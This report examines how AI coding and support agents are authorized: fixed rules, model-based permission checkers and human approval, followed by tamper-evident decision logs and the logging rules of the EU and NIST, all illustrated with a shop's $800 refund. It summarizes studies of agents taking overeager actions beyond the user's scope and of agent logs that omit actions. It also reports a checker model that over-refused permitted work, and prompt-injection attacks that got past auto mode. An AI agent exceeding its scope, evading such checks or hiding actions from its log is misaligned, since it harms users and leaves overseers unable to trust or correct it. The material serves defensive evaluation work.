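A model can judge the same action differently each time it is asked. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 actions three times. All 24 went beyond what the user was entitled to change, but the checker approved 13 the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third. A shop that relied on such a check might refuse a customer's refund in the morning and approve the same refund in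 the afternoon. A fixed rule would treat both requests alike, though it could be wrong both times.

A comparison of fixed rules, models and people needs to cover errors as well as repeatability. Any of them can approve an action that should be stopped or block one that should be allowed. A test needs to count both kinds of error, because a check that blocks everything never wrongly approves an action.

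### The Passport's public contest

Uchibeke's company, APort, ran the banking-agent contest itself and offered a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest of five levels. By March 2026 the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions by the Open Agent Passport's rules. Uchibeke compares the easiest and hardest levels:

| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
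| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |
| Decisions by the rules | 586 | 1,911 |
| Share of decisions that were denials | 1% | 100% |

(Seven of the successes at the easiest level came before the company had fully connected the rules.)

At the easiest level, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 of the 788 attempts, and the rules denied only 5 of the requests it did make. The 74.6% is therefore the success rate against a model backed by almost no rules.

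How much the zero means depends on the policy at the hardest level, which Uchibeke describes in two ways. When presenting the results, he writes that it granted no capabilities and set a limit of $0, which would have ruled out every transfer. When discussing the test's weaknesses, he writes that it permitted transfers to listed recipients within set limits. The second policy would have been a more meaningful test, because attackers would have had a real boundary to get around.

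The logged reasons for the denials don't fit the first description. With an empty list of capabilities, the Passport's published algorithm would deny every transfer for the same reason, an unknown capability. The whole contest produced 1,453 denials for that reason, but the hardest level alone produced 1,911 denials, so at least 458 of the denials at that level had another reason. The policy may have changed during the contest, or the software may run its checks in a different order from the published algorithm.

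On either description, the contest provides no count of wrong refusals at the hardest level. Participants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence. But in several sessions, the attacker got the model to treat a transfer as urgent and authorized, and the rules still blocked it because of the amount or the recipient. Overall, the PCAS tests are better evidence for fixed rules, because those agents also had to complete their tasks.

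Rules like these work on a bank transfer because its amount and recipient are separate fields. Developers often want rules that are harder to express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates what share of the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in `CLAUDE.md` files could be enforced by the product's built-in permission rules. An automated classifier put the share at 16.6%, but labels from human annotators indicate that the true share is much lower. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects.

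### The developers' own tests

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March 2026, using three sets of actions it had assembled itself.

| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

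The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the share of dangerous actions that got through. Anthropic chose that balance, and a more cautious company could accept more false alarms to let fewer dangerous actions through.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use and also the least precise. It represents 9 of 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9–30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from the generous readings of consent described earlier. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

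OpenAI tested Auto-review on its own data too. The reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, and missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of artificial prompt injections designed to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included injections meant to delete or alter data, the miss rate rose to 9.8%, mostly because the reviewer rated the damage as too minor to justify blocking the action.

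The 9.7% isn't evidence that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because one company wrote the overeager actions for its test and the other collected them from real sessions. The 0.9% is reliable only if staff were right to approve the requests, which is doubtful if people often approve requests without reading them.

### Tests with outside companies

Two later tests involved outside companies. In the first, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the project. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had kept back. According to Anthropic's August announcement, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of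 those it had previously caught.

Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include attacks Anthropic had studied while making the changes, so the result on the withheld attacks is better evidence of improvement. *Apollo Research's Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the work a pilot and gives no miss rates, and neither company states who paid for it. Apollo sells monitoring software for agents and plans more tests like this one.

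Anthropic commissioned the second test from Trajectory Labs, which used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not received. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario 10 times, for 720 attempts per model. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

Anthropic's better results come mostly from its models rather than its checker. Without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which left the checker very few to stop. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of those, so the test is stronger evidence for OpenAI's checker than for Anthropic's.

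The finding of zero successful attacks also has limits. Repeating a scenario 10 times reveals less than trying 10 different ones, and even with no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, about 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and it used its own browser tools, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

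Willison, an independent software developer who writes about prompt injection, responded that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, his *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it got past auto mode about 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code. Rehberger designed his attack specifically to beat auto mode. The two results are compatible because a checker can stop every attack in a prepared set and still fail against someone who studies the checker.

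### When nobody has stated the limit

The newest independent test, by Yang and colleagues at universities in Canada, Australia, Singapore and China, covers Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. It uses 128 maintenance tasks from a benchmark introduced in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test in which auto mode also approved most out-of-scope actions. The requests are deliberately vague. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own.

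In these tasks, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that the answer key ruled out and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%, and Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%. None of the three checkers was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

These results are far worse than Anthropic's 17%, mainly because the checkers lacked the information they needed. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the limit appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and project, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

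| Product | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

(The "before" figures come from a fresh run, so they differ slightly from those above. The Codex range covers two runs.)

The extra sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. Claude Code left the files and services in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key. In real use, somebody would have to write them, and they might be incomplete or wrong.

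A fixed rule could enforce a limit this explicit if the software could look up each file's owner and project. The rule would also avoid an error that Codex's reviewer made. In one run, the reviewer rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized but still approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A person who says "only my files" presumably wants that limit to apply even when the damage would be small.

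The text of a command can also leave out facts that a rule, model or person would need to judge it. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" for itself. The paper presents 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden in this way, each paired with a harmless task that uses the same request and command.

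| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Rules, with a model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Model that receives the command's observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last row is Caper, the researchers' system. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, gives a model a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. The rules and auto mode did about equally badly because neither had information about a command's effects, so better information made more difference than a change in who or what decided.

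Auto mode ran with a non-Anthropic agent and classifier in these tests, so its usual version might score differently. Caper also doesn't help with the shop's refunds, because the shop can't pay $80 as an experiment and then undo the payment.

### How well people review

A person may know things that aren't in the request, but has to pay attention. To test whether people do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. At one point in each session, the text of an approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

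| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the session continued, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

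The announcement doesn't report how many safe commands either side would have blocked. The test may also have suited auto mode, because a model can more easily recognize a plainly dangerous command unrelated to the task than an overeager step towards the user's goal.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

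### Whether the testers represent careful owners

The testers were working on an artificial project with no customers to lose, and they may have wanted to finish and get paid. Someone guarding a company's only database has a much stronger reason to read each request.

Anthropic's usage data provides only limited evidence of how carefully people review what an AI system asks them to approve. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they clearly read some of what they receive. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as disliking the design.

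*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a survey of 203 people who used coding agents on their own projects. Many of them worked with confidential code or live systems. The survey found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, but the difference was not significant.

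People who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. People who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others. Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes to a file, was the one encouraging habit. People who did this were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets, without close review.

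The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers who may not be typical, but it suggests that owning the project doesn't make most people careful. However, about a third of respondents said they didn't often approve anything without close review, and the tester study can't show how well people like them would do. Some of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's March test were included because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes stop such actions.

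People also do better when the question is easier to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The testers blocked 13.6%, but they faced more decisions, and quite different ones.

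A second group decided only on the 10 actions that a model referred to them. The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46% of them. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%.

The third group did worst mainly because its members avoided firm rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions referred to them. All three groups felt equally in control. Yan's result is weak evidence against fixed rules, since a firm "never" always held. But it suggests that ordinary users won't write many firm rules, and that an organization deploying agents needs to supply them.

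Approval histories are also a poor basis for new rules. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

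### The cost of a wrong refusal

How cautious a decider should be depends on the costs of its two errors. Let *p* be the probability that an action is unwanted, *H* the cost of letting an unwanted action through, and *R* the cost of refusing a wanted one. Refusing is cheaper on average when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*H* + *R*)

Suppose wrongly refusing an $80 refund costs the shop $10 in staff time and goodwill, and wrongly paying it costs $80. The shop should refuse when the chance that nobody wanted the refund is above 10/90, or about 11%. A model can make that kind of estimate. If the action would erase a database worth $1 million and a wrong refusal still costs $10, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. No model in these tests comes close to that precision, so the shop should forbid the action or require a person's approval.

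The harm from a wrong refusal also depends on what happens next. Anthropic expects most wrong refusals to make the agent retry once, and OpenAI finds that Codex completes its work another way after more than half of denials. But some refusals do much more harm. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code was often denied permission to write to memory files, and it left tasks unfinished. A refusal can even protect harmful code, as in Rehberger's attack.

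A stronger model doesn't necessarily make fewer of these mistakes. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checker with Claude Opus 5.5, the number of forbidden actions it approved fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 had refused to answer at the second stage every time, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

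Frequent interruptions also lead users to turn the checks off. According to Anthropic's August announcement, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in the mode that skips permission checks altogether. This is a good reason to let a model make routine decisions, even if a careful person would make them better. Auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

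### Dividing the decisions

Fixed rules suit decisions that an organization can make in advance from facts in its own records, such as a refund cap, the original payer's card or a daily total. They also suit the few actions that nobody should be able to talk the agent into, where consistency matters more than flexibility.

A model suits frequent decisions that depend on what someone wrote, as long as a mistake would be tolerable. It needs the relevant facts as well as the request, and even then its operator should expect it to miss some unwanted actions. Where a mistake would be very harmful, the model can still flag actions, but its approval shouldn't be enough to let one proceed.

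People are most useful when the missing fact is something only they know. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, one sentence about whose files the agent could delete prevented mistakes throughout a task, so it makes sense to ask for that sentence at the start rather than ask about each deletion. Users also seem to want to be consulted. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

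In the shop, fixed rules would check amounts and running totals, and a model would check for unrequested refunds such as the one on order 1183. Dana would decide on refunds above the usual cap, with the message and the order record in front of her. The shop would need to ask her rarely, since Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in twenty after answering 50 other requests.

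## What record each control leaves

Some unwanted refunds will get past any combination of rules, models and people, and the shop then has to find out why. Suppose its accountant notices that on 2 December the agent refunded $800 on order 1182, which cost $80. The shop's cap was $1,000 per refund that day, and Dana has since lowered it to $100. The accountant wants to know five things:

1. What happened?
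2. On whose authority did the agent act?
3. Which rule applied?
4. Why did the check allow it?
5. Would today's rule allow it?

The bank statement shows only that the shop paid the refund. Fatmi points out that an ordinary log of completed actions doesn't show whether the policy permitted the refund, no policy covered it, a person approved it, or the check failed and let it through. The shop would need to fix something different in each case.

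### One refund in five logs

A control can log only the information it receives, so each one leaves a different trace of the same refund. These invented entries are in order of time:

```
filter   {"time": "14:09:40", "text": "customer email 7731",
          "label": "injection", "score": 0.12, "result": "passed"}

sandbox  {"time": "14:09:51", "process": "python3 find_order.py",
          "host": "orders.shop.example", "result": "allowed"}

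rules    {"time": "14:10:07", "action": "issue_refund",
          "arguments": {"order": 1182, "amount_usd": 800},
          "policy": "shop.refund.v6", "state": {"refunded_today_usd": 240},
          "decision": "permit", "reason": "no_rule_broken"}

judge    {"time": "14:10:07", "action": "issue_refund",
          "arguments": {"order": 1182, "amount_usd": 800},
          "request": "My lamp arrived broken. Please refund it.",
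          "decision": "permit",
          "explanation": "The customer asked for a refund on this order."}

gateway  {"time": "14:10:08", "user": "dana@shop.example",
          "client": "support-agent", "token": "t-905",
          "endpoint": "POST /mcp", "status": 200}
```

The customer's email got a low score for planted instructions, which makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule one out. The shop should keep the email as well as the score, because a reviewer would need the email to check whether the score was right.

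The sandbox entry shows a script contacting the order service. If the sandbox log is complete and contains no connection to the payment service, the refund must have gone through the refund tool. Refused connections are worth logging too, since a script that keeps trying a blocked host may be the first sign of a hijacked agent.

The fixed rules recorded the amount, the policy version and the day's total at that moment. The judge's entry adds the customer's words and an explanation, which points to the mistake. The judge checked that the customer had asked for a refund but apparently didn't compare the amount with the price. However, a model generated the explanation, so it may not give the real cause of the decision.

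The gateway entry shows whose authority the agent used, because Dana had approved the token. Status 200 means the service accepted the request. The amount is missing because the token check doesn't use it. A gateway can log whole requests, but then its log will contain a lot of customers' data.

| Log | What happened | Whose authority | Which rule | Why the check allowed it | Would today's rule allow it |
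|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A text arrived and passed | No | The threshold, if logged | Only why the text passed | Only by scoring the text again |
| Sandbox | A process reached a file or host | Only the process's account | The profile, if logged | The file or host was on the list | Yes, for files and hosts |
| Fixed rules | A check approved a refund | Only if the harness adds it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
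| Judge | A check approved a refund | The customer's request | The instructions, if logged | An explanation | An estimate |
| Gateway | A service accepted a request | Yes | The scope, if logged | The token was valid | Only for the token |

### A decision record for the $800 refund

The accountant could match these entries by time, but two refunds in the same second would be hard to tell apart. It's safer to put the same identifier in every log and to collect the main facts in one decision record:

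```json
{
  "number": 5012,
  "time": "2026-12-02T14:10:07Z",
  "request_id": "7731-04",
  "identity": { "person": "dana@shop.example",
                "agent": "support-agent", "session": "ticket-7731" },
  "action": { "tool": "issue_refund", "order": 1182, "amount_usd": 800,
              "refund_to": "card-3", "paid_by": "card-3" },
  "policy": "shop.refund.v6",
  "state": { "max_refund_usd": 1000, "refunded_today_usd": 240 },
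  "decision": "permit",
  "reason": "no_rule_broken",
  "judge": { "model": "judge-2026-11",
             "request": "My lamp arrived broken. Please refund it.",
             "explanation": "The customer asked for a refund on this order." },
  "previous_hash": "b5a9...",
  "signature": "e71c..."
}
```

The refund went to the original card and was below the cap, so it broke neither of the shop's rules. The record also shows that neither the action nor the state included the price of the lamp, so no rule could have compared the refund with that price.

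The harness writes this record before the refund runs, so it can't contain the result. The payment service's confirmation needs a separate entry with the same `request_id`.

### Signing and chaining the records

The record is useful only if the accountant can be sure nobody has edited it. A signature protects a single record. The software that writes the log uses a private key to calculate the signature from the record's exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes $800 to $80, the signature no longer matches, and they can't make a valid new one without the private key.

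Signatures on separate records don't reveal that someone has removed a whole record. A hash chain can, because it links each record to the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that moves authorization off the machine where the agent runs, calculates each link as

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *m*ₙ)

*H* is a standard hash function called SHA-256, *n* is the record's number and *m*ₙ is its content in a fixed format. The software works as follows:

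1. It begins with an agreed starting value.
2. For each new record, it combines the previous hash with the new number and content, calculates the new hash, and stores both hashes with the record.
3. To check the log, it recalculates every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.
4. It reports the first break, which may be a missing number, a wrong link to the previous record or a wrong hash for the record itself.

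A simplified example shows what happens when someone alters an entry. Each entry's hash is the last three digits of (7 × the previous hash + the refund in dollars), and the first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Record | Refund | Original hash | Hash if record 2 is changed to $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 080 | 080 |
| 2 | $800 | 360 | 640 |
| 3 | $45 | 565 | 525 |

If a thief changes only the amount in record 2, the recalculated hash is 640 but the log still contains 360. If he replaces that hash too, the check fails at record 3, which still refers to 360. To pass the check, he has to recalculate every later hash, and the chain then ends in 525 instead of 565. The toy hash is easy to get around, since a refund of $1,800 would also give 360. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a match with SHA-256.

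A thief who controls the logging software can rebuild the whole chain, and can sign the new records if the private key is there too. The shop therefore needs to copy the latest hash regularly to somewhere he can't change it. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that refuses to overwrite files, or a transparency log, which is a public list that only accepts additions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. An outside copy of 565 would expose the rewritten chain. It would also show if someone had deleted the newest records, since the shorter chain would otherwise pass the check. It doesn't protect records written after the last copy.

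None of this stops a thief from destroying the log. As Fatmi puts it, a hash chain provides tamper evidence, not tamper resistance.

### Faramesh, the Passport and AARM compared

Most designs for action authorization include a protected log, but they differ in what they put in it.

| | Faramesh | Open Agent Passport | AARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A hash of the standard form | Tool and arguments | Tool, operation and arguments |
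| Identity | Part of the action behind the hash | The agent | Person, service account, agent, session and privileges |
| Rule | Exact policy version | A reason code | The policy that matched, and the reason |
| Circumstances | A hash of the system's state | Not listed | The session's history up to the decision |
| Result of the action | Left out | Not listed | Success or error |
| Protection | Hash chain | Signature, and a hash chain for each agent | Signature on each receipt |

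AARM requires the most information in its records. Its receipts also show who, if anyone, approved the action and how the system resolved any deferral. Errico further recommends a hash chain for the session's history, so that nobody can change the context behind a decision without leaving a trace. AARM is a specification, so a buyer still has to test whether a product follows it.

Faramesh's record is compact because it contains hashes of the action and the state. Nobody can recover the details of an $800 refund from a hash, so the shop must also keep the original actions, policies and states. Replay works only while those originals survive, although Fatmi writes that it needs nothing beyond the record. Fatmi deliberately leaves the result out because the record is meant to prove what the system decided, whether or not other software carried out the decision.

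The Passport gives a specific reason for each denial, but every approval has the same code, `oap.allowed`. For the $800 refund, the accountant would have to find the old passport to learn that the limit was $1,000. Uchibeke's cloud service also returns its decision before it writes the log entry, which takes about 9 milliseconds. The agent doesn't have to wait, but a crash before the entry is written could leave a refund with no record.

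### Replaying a decision

With fixed rules, you can determine exactly whether today's policy would allow the refund by replaying the decision. Replay runs the decision function again on the recorded action, without running the agent or moving any money. With policy version 6 and the recorded state, the function should return "permit" again. If it doesn't, either the record or the software has an error. With version 7 and its $100 cap, the function returns "deny".

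Replaying a decision with different software helps, because a faulty checker would produce the same error again. Wu and colleagues, who designed the single-use grants for approved actions, wrote a separate program to verify and replay decisions. All 34 of their fixed test cases gave the specified results.

A replay that tests a new limit on a running total has to recalculate the total after each decision. Suppose the agent refunded $150, $100 and $40 in one day, and the shop wants to know which refunds a $200 daily cap would have blocked. The recorded totals before each refund are $0, $150 and $250, so a replay that uses them denies both the $100 and the $40 refund. But the cap would have blocked the $100 refund, leaving the total at $150, and the $40 refund would have passed. Even with recalculated totals, the replay can't reproduce what the agent would have done after a denial.

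The shop may not be able to reproduce a model's judgement even if it has saved every input. Errico notes that the output can change because the model samples its words partly at random, or because its provider has updated it. Claude Code's checker gave different answers in repeated tests of the same actions.

If the provider still offers the model, the accountant could run the judge on the $800 refund 20 times and find that it approves the refund 6 times. That would help the shop decide whether to keep using the judge, but it wouldn't explain the decision on 2 December. For that, the shop needs the original explanation, the exact text the judge received, its instructions and the model version.

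### What a valid log can't prove

A valid signature on the $800 record proves that the shop's software approved the refund, but not that the approval was right. Wu and colleagues say their verification establishes only that a decision follows from the recorded rules and evidence. It doesn't establish that the evidence was true, that the system understood what the person wanted, or that the payment went out as approved.

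An action that bypasses the check leaves no decision record, and signing the other records doesn't reveal the gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a law-office agent that sends documents by email. The agent's signed log passes every test and contains three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

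Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can't settle some claims. Suppose the shop claims that Dana approved every refund, and the log contains two refunds with her approval. The agent may have made only those two, or it may have made a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be the same either way, so nobody can confirm the claim from the log alone.

Disproving the claim is much easier, because it takes only one refund in the payment service's records that has no match in a complete log of Dana's approvals. If the approval log has a gap for the hour of the refund, nobody can tell whether Dana approved it. Zhao would report the missing log as a separate fault, not as proof that Dana never approved the refund.

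Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint that introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log a harness kept about itself. The log's hash chain revealed none of them, but a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The shop can get a similar benefit by comparing its decision log with the payment service's ledger in both directions. A payment without a decision means something bypassed the check or the log lost an entry. An approval without a payment may be a failed refund or a false entry.

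Approvals need an independent record too. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email. The server that issues permissions has no matching grant, so the only evidence of approval comes from the agent's software. Dana should therefore approve large refunds in a system that she logs in to and the agent can't write to. Even then, the log can't show whether she read the request.

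For the same reason, the log must be stored where the agent can't change it. If the shop's scripts can write to the log folder, a hijacked agent can delete the record of its actions. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving each request sign a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log. The shop would get evidence of the $800 refund without trusting the agent or whoever runs it. But it would get receipts only from services that adopt the protocol, and the published measurements cover only the speed of the cryptographic steps.

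### Private data in the log

A full record of the $800 refund contains the customer's message, the card and the purchase. Thousands of such records would be worth stealing. Keeping them for longer than necessary may violate privacy law, but deleting one would normally break the hash chain.

*aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from fingerprints of the private content, not from the content itself. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, marks the record as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction. The record stays in the chain, so the shop can still prove that it approved a refund at that time, but the shop can no longer read the customer's email or replay a decision that depended on it.

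Someone could work out a card number from its fingerprint. Card numbers follow a known pattern, so they could hash the likely numbers and look for a match. The shop should leave card numbers out of its logs and use an internal label such as `card-3` instead.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event and can disclose events one at a time. An outside auditor could then read about the $800 refund without reading other customers' messages.

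### How OpenAI uses Codex's logs

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes how these logs work in practice. OpenAI's staff use Codex inside a sandbox. The network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Staff log in through OpenAI's workspace and can't override administrators' requirements.

Codex can log users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, the use of MCP servers, and network connections that the proxy allowed or refused. It exports these events through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for sending logs to other software. When something looks wrong, OpenAI's security team uses them like this:

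1. Security software on an employee's computer raises an alert, for example because Codex has done something unusual.
2. An AI agent that sorts alerts looks up the original request, the tool calls, the approvals, the results and any blocked connections.
3. It assesses whether this was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something that needs escalation.
4. The security team reviews its analysis.

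OpenAI finds that traditional security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and the team has to work out why. Codex's logs add the user's request and the approvals. The security software's logs are a record that Codex didn't write, which is the kind of independent evidence Zhao recommends. OpenAI also uses Codex's logs to find out how often the sandbox blocks people and which settings need adjusting. It doesn't publish how many alerts the system handles or how often the AI agent misjudges one.

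Other companies don't get these records automatically. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex exports no logs by default. If a company turns the export on, Codex records only the length of each prompt unless the company also chooses to store the text, as OpenAI does internally. Under the default settings, an investigator wouldn't have the user's request, which is often the best evidence of why the agent acted.

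Codex's log entry for an approval decision includes the outcome and whether the decision came from a user or the configuration. The documentation's summary of that entry doesn't mention a policy version, so a company that wants to replay decisions should archive its configuration separately. If the sandbox on a user's machine blocks network access, Codex can't send its logs, so the company has to permit a connection to the log collector.

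OpenAI advises companies to store prompts only if company policy explicitly permits it, to limit who can read the logs and to set a retention period. Prompts can include source code, and tool arguments and results can be just as sensitive.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the providers of these systems and the organizations that use them to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months.

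These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because the technical standards and the national bodies that assess compliance were behind schedule. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives 27 July 2026 as the date the change took effect. The new dates are:

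- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, which Annex I covers.

The new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. All three logging articles are in those sections. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is.

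Zhao objects that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A system might meet the requirement and still not record the policy version behind a decision. Standards could specify these details, but in late September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft, and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

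Zhao also examined a draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops OAuth and other internet standards. The draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but the minimum fields include only the requested action, not its arguments, such as the recipient or amount. A log with only the minimum fields could have identical entries for an $80 refund and an $800 refund. The draft is still changing and creates no legal duty.

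### What NIST asks for

In the United States, the audit controls in NIST's SP 800-53 are the usual reference. Federal agencies have to apply the catalogue, and many companies follow it voluntarily. Five of its controls bear directly on an agent's log:

| Control | What it asks for | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| AU-3, content of audit records | The type of event, time, place, source, outcome and identities involved | An entry for each refund, naming Dana and the agent |
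| AU-9, protection of audit information | Protection against unauthorized access, changes and deletion | A log that the agent's scripts can't reach |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, did something | A signed record that links the refund to Dana's authority |
| AU-11, retention | Keeping records long enough for later investigations | A fixed period, followed by redaction |
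| AU-12, record generation | Systems that produce the chosen records | Logging in the harness and at the payment service |

AU-3's basic list covers what happened and who was involved, but not which rule allowed the action. An optional enhancement to AU-3 lets an organization record the rule too. Organizations should do this for agents, because without the policy version the accountant can't tell whether a rule allowed the action or no rule covered it.

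NIST is also considering guidance specific to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper it published in February 2026, asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. According to *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, the project would examine how to trace each action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the authority. For the $800 refund, that would mean linking the payment to the support agent and then to Dana.

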